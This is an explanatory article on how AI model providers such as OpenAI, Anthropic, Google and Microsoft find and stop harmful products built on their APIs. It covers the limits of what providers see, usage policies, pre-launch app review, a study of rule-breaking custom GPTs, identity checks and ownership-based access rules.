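# How AI model providers detect and stop harmful products built on their APIs

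## What a provider can see of the products built on its model

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large AI models on their own computers and sell access to them through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model and receive answers. Other firms buy that access and build products with it, such as tutoring apps, customer-service bots, coding tools and companion apps. The *provider* runs the model. The *developer*, a firm or a single person, holds an account with the provider and builds a product, or *integration*, that calls the model. The *end user* uses the product, usually has no account with the provider, and may not know which company's model is answering.

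Some of these products do harm. Every large provider has a *usage policy*, a binding list of forbidden and restricted uses, and can cut off a developer who breaks it. But the provider first has to find out what the developer has built, and through the API it sees only requests and the model's answers, not the product itself.

### One request from a homework app

In a hypothetical homework-help app for secondary-school students, a fourteen-year-old asks for 400 words on why the French Revolution began. The phone sends the request to the developer's server, which adds several things to it before sending it to the provider.

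A request from a tutoring app, for example, includes an API key, a secret string that links the request to the developer's account and billing. It also includes the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which might describe a patient tutor who explains ideas in plain language and stays off other subjects. The student's question follows, usually with the earlier turns of the conversation. The sample request in OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers, is simpler, with a model name, one user message, a cap on the length of the answer and a safety identifier. The identifier is a pseudonymous code that lets OpenAI distinguish between an app's end users. OpenAI recommends but does not require these identifiers, and it advises developers to create them by hashing a username or email address, so that it receives a scrambled string instead.

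By the time the provider returns the model's 400-word answer, the system prompt, the question and the answer have all passed through its machines, along with some metadata about the call. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google collects paying developers' account settings and billing history, the number of tokens (word fragments) in each prompt and response, any safety filter the call triggered, and technical details that may include IP addresses. In the homework app's case, the IP address would normally belong to the developer's server, so Google would learn little about the student from it. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring* page, the company also keeps the prompts, accompanying context and outputs to look for violations.

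The system prompt is the most useful information a provider can see about a product, because it is often the only place where the developer describes in plain words what the product is for. But a developer with something to hide can write a bland system prompt, or leave it empty and put the real instructions in the user message.

### What stays out of view

The provider receives the request, but not the app's advertising or the screen on which the student reads the answer. If the developer promotes the app as a way to hand in essays that no teacher will catch, its request for 400 words on the French Revolution would read the same as one from an honest tutoring service that offers model answers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid academic dishonesty, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids people to submit AI-assisted work without permission or attribution. The provider can't tell from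 the request whether the app breaks either rule, because that depends on how the app is advertised and what the student does with the text afterwards.

The student's age is also missing unless the student mentions it, and whether the app is allowed can depend on age under rules that differ by provider. Google bars developers from using the Gemini API in any app that is aimed at under-18s or that they are likely to use, so the homework app would break its terms. Anthropic allows products for minors if the developer follows extra guidelines. In the services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025, developers agreed not to let minors use its services without a parent's or guardian's consent. A provider can only guess at ages from clues such as the school subjects or a system prompt that mentions ninth grade.

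A provider also can't see what happens to its model's answer after sending it to the developer's server. The server can remove a warning, add a product recommendation, or run the text through another program that makes it sound like a teenager wrote it. It can also divide the work among several models. For example, one provider's model might draft an essay, a rival's might rewrite it to get past plagiarism detectors, and a model that the developer has downloaded and runs itself might make the pictures. Each provider would see only its own part of the work, which might look harmless.

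A provider, like anyone else, can install an app built on its model and read the adverts for it. Under its general API terms, Google may open and use a developer's product to check compliance, and the developer may not interfere. But someone has to decide which app to open, and an API key alone does not show which product uses it.

### Four kinds of harmful integration

How much the narrow view matters depends on what is wrong with the product.

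The plainest case is a product built to do harm, such as an app that undresses people in photographs or a service that sells fake reviews. Anthropic forbids such tools as well as their output. For example, a developer may not build infrastructure for networks of fake accounts or market it as a service. The developer of a harmful product knows the rules and will disguise its purpose. If the output is explicit, a classifier (an automated model that scores requests or outputs for likely violations) can still catch it. But a single fake review looks like a real one, so to recognise that business a provider needs to see the pattern across thousands of requests, know who the customer is, or look at the sales page.

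Lawful products that are built carelessly pose a different problem. Suppose the homework app's developer never considered that students type in things besides homework, and the friendly tutor answered a question about skipping meals with a diet plan. An honest developer has no reason to disguise anything, so the system prompt will probably be accurate, and the fault is what it leaves out. A classifier may flag the worst answers, but finding the missing safeguard takes someone who uses the product as a student would, whether a reviewer before launch or a parent after it. Some careless mistakes don't appear in the traffic. Anthropic requires consumer-facing chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface. If a developer means to put the notice in the interface and forgets, the provider can't see that it is missing, because it never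 receives that screen. The notice also doesn't have to name Anthropic or its model Claude, so a student who wanted to complain to the provider might not know where to write.

Sometimes the product is sound and its users abuse it. Someone might sign up for a homework app and have the tutor write phishing emails. The provider can find evidence of this in the traffic, but every request from the app arrives under the same API key. If the provider cannot tell the users apart, it must either tolerate the abuser or cut off everyone. Safety identifiers, which are codes the developer assigns to its users, are meant to solve this problem. OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide explains that the company can use them to block individual end users without cutting off the rest of the developer's organisation. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026), documentation for a service that passes developers' requests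 on to many models, lists Anthropic and Meta alongside OpenAI as providers that can use such codes. The scheme depends on the developer's good faith, because a developer who wanted to hide a heavy abuser could give every request a new code.

The last kind is unauthorised resale. A developer, or a thief with a developer's key, sells raw access to people whom the provider has turned away or never heard of. The violation lies in who is sending the requests, so there may be no product to judge and each request may be ordinary. A provider looks for accounts whose traffic has no common purpose, such as one that sends dozens of unrelated system prompts under a single key. Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required intermediaries, meaning services that give third parties direct access to its models, to get its approval first. An app does not need that approval merely because it uses a model to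 power its features.

The provider needs to tell these cases apart. Closing the account is the obvious response to the fake-review business, but closing the homework app's account over one phisher would take the tutor away from every student who uses it.

### How the rules pass down the chain

A provider typically has no contract with the end users of products built on its model. The API terms of xAI, the company behind the Grok models, allow a developer to offer its product to end users but state that this creates no direct contractual relationship between them and xAI. Providers therefore bind the developer by contract and hold it responsible for everyone who uses its product.

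Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, require the developer and its users to follow the usage policy, and make the developer responsible for all activity under its account. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that the developer or any user is breaking the rules. If a third party sues Anthropic over a violation, the developer must defend the claim and cover the loss. The clause most relevant to detection requires the developer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and how it uses the service. This lets Anthropic ask about what it cannot see, though something must first prompt it to do so.

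OpenAI's May 2025 agreement similarly made developers responsible for people who reach the model through their applications, and required developers to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the applications themselves. A revised agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) argues that such policies shift responsibility and liability from the company that built the technology to the people who use it. In Klyman's view, they may restrain corporate users, who fear lawsuits, but are unlikely to change how the average individual behaves. They can also place responsibility on people who are in no position to bear it, such as someone in distress who turns to a model for help with self-harm. The homework app raises the same problem for developers, since a two-person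 start-up can sign a promise about how thousands of teenagers will behave. The signed agreement gives the provider grounds to act once it learns of a violation, but doesn't help it detect one.

### What the policies forbid

Klyman's paper also gives the most careful count of what these policies contained in April 2024. It covers 30 makers of foundation models, large general-purpose models that others adapt to their own ends. Twelve of them released their main model's weights for download, so not all were providers in the sense used here. For each maker, Klyman looked for restrictions in the terms of service, then in the licence of its best-known model, then in any separate document that those two made binding. Klyman read every policy line by line and listed each distinct forbidden use, then reread them all, marking a 1 where a policy named that use in near-identical language and a 0 where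 it did not. This produced a grid of 30 makers against 127 restrictions.

Anthropic's policy listed the most bans, 69. OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian company, listed 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates listed 6. Disinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 of the 30 policies, but child sexual abuse appeared in only 21. Klyman took the prominence of disinformation as a sign that some makers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm or legal liability. That inference looks weak, because all 30 policies also banned illegal content, which covers child sexual abuse material whether or not a policy names it. The totals measure how finely a company itemises its bans, so Anthropic's higher total does not make it the stricter company, and Klyman cautions against reading the totals that way.

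It is more informative about gaps. Klyman identified three subjects on which major companies had no explicit rule. Two and a half years later, some of those gaps have closed and a new one has opened.

| Subject | Explicit ban in April 2024 | OpenAI now | Anthropic now | Google now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | 9 of 30, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans deception and voter suppression; no general ban | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes; no general ban |
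| Weapons | 7 of 30, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Bans development, procurement and use | Bans development, design and illegal acquisition | No separate line; bans on violence and illegal goods cover part of it |
| Eating disorders | 4 of 30, none of these three | Bans promotion and facilitation | Bans promotion and facilitation | No separate line; bans facilitating self-harm |

In 2025, Anthropic replaced its blanket ban on political uses with limits on deceptive or disruptive ones, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. Google has changed its policy least. The list in its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is far shorter than the other two, and the company said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that this latest rewrite introduced no new policies.

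Many of the rules now in force concern the product and the people around it more than the text. OpenAI forbids developers to offer tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic has widened its requirements for high-risk uses such as legal advice, lending and hiring. In 2025, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, these requirements applied only where the model's output reached consumers. They now apply, for instance, to anyone who uses Claude to recommend which job applicants to reject. A qualified person must review the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the applicant must be told that AI played a part. An employer could skip both steps and still send Anthropic the same requests, so the requests alone would not reveal the violation.

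The public lists also do not fully show what a particular developer may do. OpenAI grants specific partners case-by-case exceptions to some restrictions, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions by contract for certain government customers. An outsider who finds a product that plainly breaks the published policy therefore cannot rule out that the provider has approved it.

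## Reviewing applications before they launch

A provider that cannot tell a product's purpose from its traffic can ask the developer before the product launches. OpenAI reviewed applications this way in the early years of its API and stopped in November 2022. Microsoft did too, but has since limited its review to a few sensitive services.

### What the developer submitted

Developers filling in OpenAI's now-retired Pre-Launch Review Request form gave a LinkedIn profile, a company and a website, confirmed that they had read the rules on permitted uses, and described the product in no more than five lines. They also stated who the customers would be, the longest text an end user could type in and the longest answer the model could return. Another field was for precautions, such as rate limits, content filters, human checks on the output and notices that an AI had written it. Packt's *Exploring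 GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, recommended drafting the answers in a separate document because there were so many questions.

The closest thing to a test was a video of up to two minutes per feature, in which the developer had to show the app handling several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate. For the homework app, that might have been a student asking the tutor about skipping meals. Developers who had never considered such a question had to think of one, which was probably the form's most useful effect. But they chose the input themselves and could keep recording until the answer looked right.

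OpenAI usually replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or a request for more information. It limited how much text an app could process and, by default, capped the length of inputs and answers. It asked developers who wanted higher limits to provide a few sample prompts.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that one of these conditions, a cap on the length of answers, had little effect on policy violations. The company had set the cap because earlier influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading texts by hand. It learned this by letting a few customers generate longer texts, and came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the bigger danger.

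The form barely addressed later changes. OpenAI advised developers to keep a copy of their answers in case they submitted another feature, so it evidently expected them to come back as the product grew, but it left that decision to them. The homework app's developer could have turned the tutor into a flirtatious companion by editing one system prompt, and the requests would still have arrived under the same API key.

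### Project December

Jason Rohrer, a game designer, refused OpenAI's conditions and lost access. In the summer of 2020, he had used a borrowed beta-testing credential to build Project December, a website where anyone could text with chatbots running on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. Visitors could talk to ready-made characters, such as a friendly companion named Samantha, or design their own, as one man did to stand in for his dead fiancée.

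Futurism reported that after OpenAI found out about the project, the company told Rohrer to either dilute it to prevent possible misuse or shut it down. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, OpenAI's conditions included a monitoring tool, which Rohrer refused to accept. On September 1, 2021, Rohrer posted the company's email, calling it Samantha's "death sentence" and the people behind it "unimaginative, uncurious".

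OpenAI objected to the site's design because letting strangers build any personality they liked might lead to a harmful conversation. Review can identify this kind of risk before such a conversation happens, while a scan of the grieving man's messages would not have raised the concern. But OpenAI made this judgement about a year after the site opened, because Rohrer had never gone through the approval process. A provider that reviews only developers who apply also needs a way to find those who don't.

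### How OpenAI stopped reviewing

In March 2021, more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). That was few enough to judge one at a time, and the changelog for OpenAI's usage policies lists "detailed case-by-case requirements" that month. Two weeks before that entry, OpenAI had clarified that it would not permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts. By November, it also had a list of uses it would almost always approve.

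The same month, OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for the API, so developers in supported countries could start experimenting immediately. They still needed a review before launching an application. In March 2022 the company reorganised its rules under the heading "App Review", and in June it sorted applications into categories, each with its own requirements.

OpenAI then ended the process in two steps. From October 25, 2022, developers no longer had to wait for an answer before launching. The App Registration form required only a description of about two sentences, a video of under two minutes, and confirmation that the app followed the policy and sent end-user IDs, the forerunners of today's safety identifiers. A developer in the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process* called this "a sort of self-assessment", with the app's owner bearing the loss if OpenAI later found a violation.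 On November 9, OpenAI dropped registration too and said it would use automated and manual monitoring to look for violations.

OpenAI said it stopped requiring developers to register their apps because monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and reduce "up-front friction", according to text a developer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. The following March, a spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* that reviewers had approved the overwhelming majority of apps and that the company's monitoring had improved significantly over the past year. OpenAI would now monitor developers' traffic and investigate suspicious apps instead of requiring approval before launch.

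The approval rate is weaker evidence than it seems. It excludes everyone who read the list of forbidden uses and never applied, and it counts an app as a simple pass even if OpenAI approved it only after the developer added a filter.

OpenAI's experience of misuse supports the change better. By March 2022 the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, many of them in ways it had not anticipated in its guidelines or had not expected to be common, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. A reviewer with a list of expected harms would not have known to ask about these, but a provider that monitors traffic has a chance of noticing them.

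TechCrunch also pointed to commercial motives, which are compatible with the official ones. Automation reduced the work for OpenAI's review staff and let the company take on more apps while it was under pressure to turn a profit after a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft. Neither of OpenAI's statements included figures for violations before and after the change, so the only evidence that monitoring prevents more misuse is the company's own claim.

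### Approval for the sensitive cases

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, kept general registration for longer. Under the 2024 terms in Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, only approved business customers and partners could use the models. Each customer had to declare every intended use on a form, could not use the service for anything else, and had to submit another form to add a use later. This directly addressed the problem of changing products, but it was awkward. Microsoft at first made customers reapply to the whole service for each new use, then switched to a quicker procedure.

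Most Azure customers no longer need to register. Microsoft's current terms require registration only from customers who want to use a "Limited Access" model, switch off content filters or modify abuse monitoring. Only customers who are managed by a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can get permission to weaken those safeguards. Registration now often depends on the model's capability instead of the customer's product. For example, when GPT-5 launched on Azure in 2025, Brady (2025), a Microsoft programme manager, listed it as requiring registration. OpenAI also restricts access to its models for finding and exploiting software flaws. According to its *Changelog*, security testers need separate approval to use GPT-5.6 Cyber.

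A few services still require approval for each use. To get access to Azure OpenAI in Microsoft's cloud for the US government, customers must register every use on the form *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud*, and may choose only from the uses listed there. For facial recognition, Microsoft lets anyone use software that detects whether a picture contains a face, but it vets customers who want to identify or verify whose face it is, and it bars US police departments from its face recognition services. When it introduced this rule, Microsoft gave existing customers a year to get their applications approved, and those without approval were to lose access on June 30, 2023. According to Microsoft's guidance for its limited-access services, customers wait five to ten business days for a decision, sometimes longer. Microsoft rejects any request sent from a personal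 email address.

OpenAI has also brought back approval for governments. Its October 2025 policy already required OpenAI's review for national security and intelligence uses. Since November 20, 2026, the requirement has also covered law enforcement, and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists it alongside the new approval rule for intermediaries. OpenAI reviews the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Each approval covers only the specific partner, use and conditions, so a police force approved to summarise case files would need new approval to rank suspects.

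The standards come from OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships. David Kris, whom OpenAI describes as a leading national security expert, helped the company draw them up. OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, or uses that evade legal oversight. It does not rule out military targeting. For systems that automate much of the targeting process, reviewers are to consider how close the system comes to the use of force and whether people can effectively manage it. Past decisions will serve as precedents, which the company compares to a body of case law, but it promises to share them only internally.

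Review before launch matters more for government agencies than it did for consumer apps. OpenAI accepts that in some highly sensitive settings its view of how an agency uses the model "may appropriately be limited". It proposes audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk warrants them, and wants government oversight officials to have access. When OpenAI can see little of the traffic, stopping misuse depends heavily on what the agency told it beforehand and on whether those officials do their job.

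### What store review lets through

App stores offer a better test of how well review works, because outsiders can inspect the products that got in. In November 2023 OpenAI began letting people make custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, files and tools. It opened a store for them in January 2024, and used automated checks, human reviewers and user reports to keep out GPTs that broke its rules. Because GPTs run inside ChatGPT and not through a developer's own server, OpenAI can read their instructions and open their public pages, so it can see far more of them than of an ordinary API integration.

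In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues measured what the store contained anyway. Every two weeks from March 2024, their software searched the store for each of the 10,000 most common English words and recorded the results. By late October it had collected 755,297 GPTs. A language model then scored each one against 11 kinds of forbidden use, based only on the GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions.

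To choose a cut-off score, two of the researchers labelled 459 GPTs by hand. At the score they chose, about 74% of the GPTs the model flagged in that sample were real violations, and the model caught 83% of the sample's violations. Applying the method to the whole collection produced 3,166 candidates. Two researchers read each one and kept it only if both judged it a violation, which left 2,051 GPTs by 1,634 builders. Some of these GPTs fell into more than one category.

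| Category | GPTs | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 | Hacking guides, hardware-ID spoofing |
| Fraud | 544 | Getting AI-written text past detectors |
| Economic harm | 338 | Sports betting and gambling |
| Pornography | 174 | Adult content, sexual companions |
| Physical harm | 156 | Weapons and warfare |
| Malware | 148 | Malicious code, penetration testing |
| Hate speech | 123 | Insult bots, imitations of Andrew Tate |
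| Privacy violation | 50 | Scraping personal data |
| Political lobbying | 26 | Campaign material |
| Government decisions | 8 | Immigration and asylum |

The eleventh category was child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no GPTs in it.

The total comes to roughly one GPT in 370. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many GPTs its review turned away, so this figure is not the review's failure rate. It probably undercounts the violations in the store, because the method would have missed GPTs with innocent descriptions. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reported eight violations among 1,000 GPTs that its researchers examined by hand, about three times the rate. With so few cases, the difference may not mean much, and one of the eight was an "Anti-Communist GPT" counted for its political subject, which OpenAI's ban on campaigning may not cover.

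On September 11, 2024, Shen and colleagues reported to OpenAI the 1,804 violators they had found so far, and by September 25, 1,316 of them were gone. OpenAI seems to have agreed with most of the list, although many of the GPTs on it had been in the store for months. The researchers had found them with a cheap language model and two human readers, using only publicly visible text, while OpenAI could also read the GPTs' underlying instructions when reviewing them.

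One GPT, which promised to make machine-written text undetectable, had reached 300,000 interactions and ranked 18th worldwide in the store's writing category. Another builder published 97 GPTs in four hours, all for evading AI detectors. After OpenAI apparently removed a GPT called "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]", its builder published a new one called "Vortex GPT" within days. Only five builders replaced a removed GPT like this, so most removals seem to have lasted.

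Some builders did hide what they were doing. In a separate check, the researchers ran the web addresses on GPT pages through VirusTotal, a service that combines results from dozens of security firms, and found 50 malicious domains across 446 GPTs. One builder advertised a trading platform through 21 GPTs, all linking to an address that VirusTotal rated harmless but that led to a suspected phishing site when clicked. A reviewer who checked the link without following it would have approved all 21 GPTs.

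GPTs that passed the store's review did not always deliver what they offered, because the underlying model still refused some requests. When the researchers put the suggested questions to 1,314 of the violating GPTs, those without extra tools answered 84% of the time in the malware category but only 46% for hate speech.

OpenAI is phasing out custom GPTs, most of which are due to retire on December 11, 2026, according to its *Sharing and publishing GPTs*. It is moving their builders to plugins, which can combine instructions, files and connections to outside services. On paper, the review for plugins is stricter. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require anyone submitting a plugin to verify their identity and, if the plugin needs a login, to supply a working demo account with sample data, so that a reviewer can use the product instead of watching a video of it. Builders must also list separately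 each operation the model can call, so that they cannot add new ones behind a generic command after approval.

OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) forbid developers from hiding what an app does when they submit it. OpenAI may test an app at any time and remove it for any reason, but the terms don't require it to monitor apps. The GPTracker counts predate these rules, so they can't show whether the tighter review works better.

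### Delay, cost and changing products

Pre-launch review works best with careless developers, who will answer honestly and may fix a problem once asked about it. The maker of the homework app would have had to say who its customers were and what happened when a student went off topic, and neither answer appears in the API traffic. Someone selling fake reviews would have claimed to be building a marketing assistant. The form still has some value in that case, because the provider can close the account over the false answer without proving harm.

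The delay of two business days was short for a company that had spent months on a product, though annoying for someone who had built one over a weekend. Staffing is the harder problem. OpenAI reported in *Introducing the GPT Store* that people had created over three million custom GPTs in two months, or about 50,000 a day. Many of those were never published, but if each had needed five minutes of a reviewer's time, OpenAI would have needed more than 500 people working eight hours a day, weekends included. Automated screening is much cheaper, as the GPTracker team's method demonstrated, and OpenAI could have people read only what the software flags, though this would still cover only what the developer chose to write down.

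Changes after approval are a bigger problem for API products than for those in a store. OpenAI can reread a custom GPT at any time, but it would not see a new screen or advertising campaign for the homework app. Requiring a new review for every change would be impractical for software that developers update daily. Microsoft's old rule, which required customers to declare a new use but not a new version, was more sensible, though it relied on customers to recognize when a use was new.

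An app's declared purpose also helps a provider spot misuse after launch. If a provider knows that an account belongs to a homework tutoring app, it has reason to look closer when the account suddenly generates sexual role-play or thousands of product reviews. Without that knowledge, the reviews might look like the work of an ordinary marketing firm. OpenAI gave up this point of comparison when it stopped registering apps. By then, it was asking most developers for only two sentences and a short video.

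## Checking who the customer is

OpenAI no longer reviews ordinary apps before launch, but it again asks some developers how they intend to use its models, now as part of an identity check. Banks have long run such know-your-customer (KYC) checks on people and companies.

A bank first identifies the customer, which Jackson Wood, of the software company Descartes Systems Group, says requires a name, date of birth, address and identification number. If the customer is a company, the bank also wants to know who ultimately owns or controls it (its "beneficial owners"), since a company that looks respectable could belong to anyone. It then examines what the customer does and where the money comes from, and checks more closely those who seem more likely to launder money or finance terrorism. The checks continue after the account opens because companies change owners and lines of business.

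AI providers have adopted these parts unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic check identity documents, but only for some customers. Anthropic has strict rules about ownership, but its list of what companies should have ready for a check doesn't mention owners. OpenAI mostly decides how closely to check a customer by which model they want, whereas a bank rates the customer's risk. Continuing review is the least developed part, and the clearest written duties to report changes apply to customers doing cybersecurity work.

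### OpenAI's organisation verification

Developers can use some of OpenAI's models without showing identification. According to OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for verification before a customer can use certain products, features, models or programmes. Some of these require identity verification, some require business verification, and some require both.

To verify their identity with OpenAI, a person photographs a physical, unexpired government ID and may also have to take a selfie that matches the photo on the ID. It does not accept photocopies, screenshots or digital driving licences. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify more may lose access.

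For business verification, the developer gives the company's legal name as it appears in official records, its address and, if OpenAI asks, a tax or registration number, official documents and proof of authority to act for the company. OpenAI may compare these with business registers and tax records, and may screen the company for compliance problems. It also asks for accurate information about the organisation's activities or its intended use of the models. The maker of the homework app could meet this requirement with a sentence about tutoring. In its old review form, OpenAI asked for a video of the app handling an awkward question, but the new procedure has no equivalent.

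The help page doesn't list the models that require verification, but error messages have been more specific. In the forum thread *Gpt-images-1 403;What are the conditions for requesting this model gpt-image-1?*, a developer in OpenAI's top spending tier posted an error message refusing access to that image model until the organisation verified itself, so high spending evidently did not exempt customers. In another thread, *My API key test Null because I can’t validate org*, a forum member tried an unverified account and confirmed that it couldn't use the latest reasoning models. Both threads date from 2025, and OpenAI may have changed which models require verification since then.

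The procedure was simpler when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, a developer needed a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. *OpenAI Launches API Organization Verification for Advanced Access*, a news item from the launch, reported that verification took a few minutes. OpenAI said it introduced verification because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies.

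Under the 90-day rule, a developer whose organisation OpenAI had banned could wait three months and verify a new one with the same passport, and could repeat this about four times a year. The current rule limits each person to one organisation, with no waiting period after which they can verify another, but it also restricts honest developers. A freelancer who builds products for five clients can verify only one of them, and an employee who verified a former employer may have trouble verifying their own start-up. At the outset, the research firm Forrester guessed in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* that OpenAI wanted to tie each developer to a single client organisation, which makes organisations easier to vet, and to keep out developers from hostile countries.

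A developer who fails the check keeps whatever access they already had. Failing can be a serious loss for an honest start-up that needs the newest model. It matters much less to someone selling fake reviews, because an older model can write convincing ones.

### Whether Anthropic checks API customers

Anthropic began introducing identity checks in April 2026 and uses an outside company, Persona, to run them. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity and business verification "for a few use cases" but doesn't name them. Users may see a verification request when they try to use certain capabilities, or during what Anthropic calls routine platform integrity checks. Individuals need a physical photo ID and may have to take a selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also provide its legal name, address and registration number. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location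 and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) also lists access from a country that Anthropic doesn't support and unauthorised resale as triggers.

Most of the reported checks apply to Claude subscribers rather than developers who build on the API. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026) reported that from July 8 Anthropic would require verification for personal accounts when it suspected abuse or an underage user, and that the change did not apply to corporate clients or API users. This source is only a short news summary, but its account is consistent with Anthropic's contracts. API customers sign commercial terms, while a separate agreement covers consumer products such as Claude.ai, so new consumer terms would not bind API customers.

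Anthropic can still check API customers. The same commercial terms oblige them to help verify their identity if Anthropic asks, and its procedure for organisations gives it a way to do so. Didit, a company that sells identity verification, quotes Anthropic as saying that it was tightening verification for educational, research and start-up accounts after resellers had set up thousands of fraudulent accounts. These types of account may well include API accounts. Anthropic most likely checks API customers when it has a reason to. It has not announced a rule like OpenAI's, which requires every organisation to verify itself before using a particular model.

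The two companies also handle failed checks differently. Anthropic allows several attempts, then invites the customer to submit a form so that its staff can review the case. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result, and it won't give further details about a decision, although some customers may be able to retry or appeal.

### Fewer restrictions for customers who prove more

Security testers and attackers ask a model many of the same questions, such as where a program is weak and whether an attack on it would work. If a provider refuses to answer anyone, it hampers the people who fix the flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore relax some restrictions for customers who submit to more scrutiny.

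OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has two levels. Daybreak Blue is meant for most defensive work, such as reviewing code or analysing malware, and uses general-purpose models. Daybreak Red is for customers who test whether a flaw can be exploited, and gives them access to models that OpenAI trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber.

To apply for OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a penetration-testing firm, which breaks into clients' systems with their permission, would first fill in a form about itself, its main contact, its relationship with OpenAI and how it plans to use the models. An ID check and some basic questions about the business follow, according to *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Romanian version of OpenAI's application page. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that approval for Daybreak Blue covers only a particular person or service, API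 organisation and project, model and product. Neither that approval nor a verified identity gives the firm access to Daybreak Red.

OpenAI rates the cybersecurity risk of GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical", a level above the "High" it gives GPT-5.6 Cyber. Before using GPT-6 Cyber, a customer must also list the internet addresses it will send requests from. Customers in the programme have also needed hardware passkeys, small physical devices that prove who is logging in, to reach the most advanced cyber models since September 1, 2026, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. The passkey requirement addresses a weakness of ordinary API access, in which anyone with a copied key can pass for the customer.

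The contract goes further than ordinary verification by requiring the firm to guarantee that its answers on the form are true and to tell OpenAI in writing if they change. Failure to do so is a material breach. This gives OpenAI something close to a bank's continuing review, although it depends on customers to report on themselves. The firm must also cover third parties' claims arising from misuse of its credentials, without the usual cap on its liability, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this.

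The programme also largely avoids the problem of products built on a model, because customers may use their access only for their own staff and may not share or sell the capabilities to others without OpenAI's written consent. The penetration-testing firm can let its employees use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but would need that consent to build an app on it for clients. A company that serves thousands of outside users through an ordinary model may face no check, even though OpenAI applies its most thorough check to customers whose end users are their own employees.

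OpenAI does not expect these measures to stop all misuse. Approved customers get access to a more capable model after proving their identity, but OpenAI keeps its automated safeguards running for them. Approval also does not automatically include zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs.

Anthropic's usage policy names two similar schemes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program, through which customers can apply for adjusted safeguards. Each programme has its own eligibility criteria. Biology has the same overlap between good and bad uses as security. A vaccine researcher may need to discuss what makes a virus spread, and Anthropic's real-time filters may block the answer because someone trying to make the virus spread faster could also use it. In both fields, a request's legitimacy depends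 partly on the institution behind it, so an identity check is more useful than it would be for a tutoring app.

### Where the customer is and who owns it

Anthropic also uses identity to decide whether some customers may use its models at all. Its list of supported countries excludes China and Russia, among others. Companies from those countries had been getting around the list by buying access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) prohibited this by barring companies controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

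A Singapore firm that belongs to a parent in Shenzhen is therefore barred, and a firm in which two Chinese companies each hold 30% seems to be barred too. Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that the companies can't easily refuse. It also worried that these companies could use Claude's answers to train competing models. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted that OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, but Anthropic presented its ownership rule as going further than the existing restrictions.

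The rule came back into the news in November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) had announced a new policy, effective November 12, in which most of the changes were meant to clarify existing rules. The company also clarified its rules on regions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) summarises these as excluding any entity that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that is majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations there. Russian media reported this as a new ban on employees of Russian companies abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the November page with the May version and found the two lists identical. The rule already covered such employees before November, even those working in a supported country.

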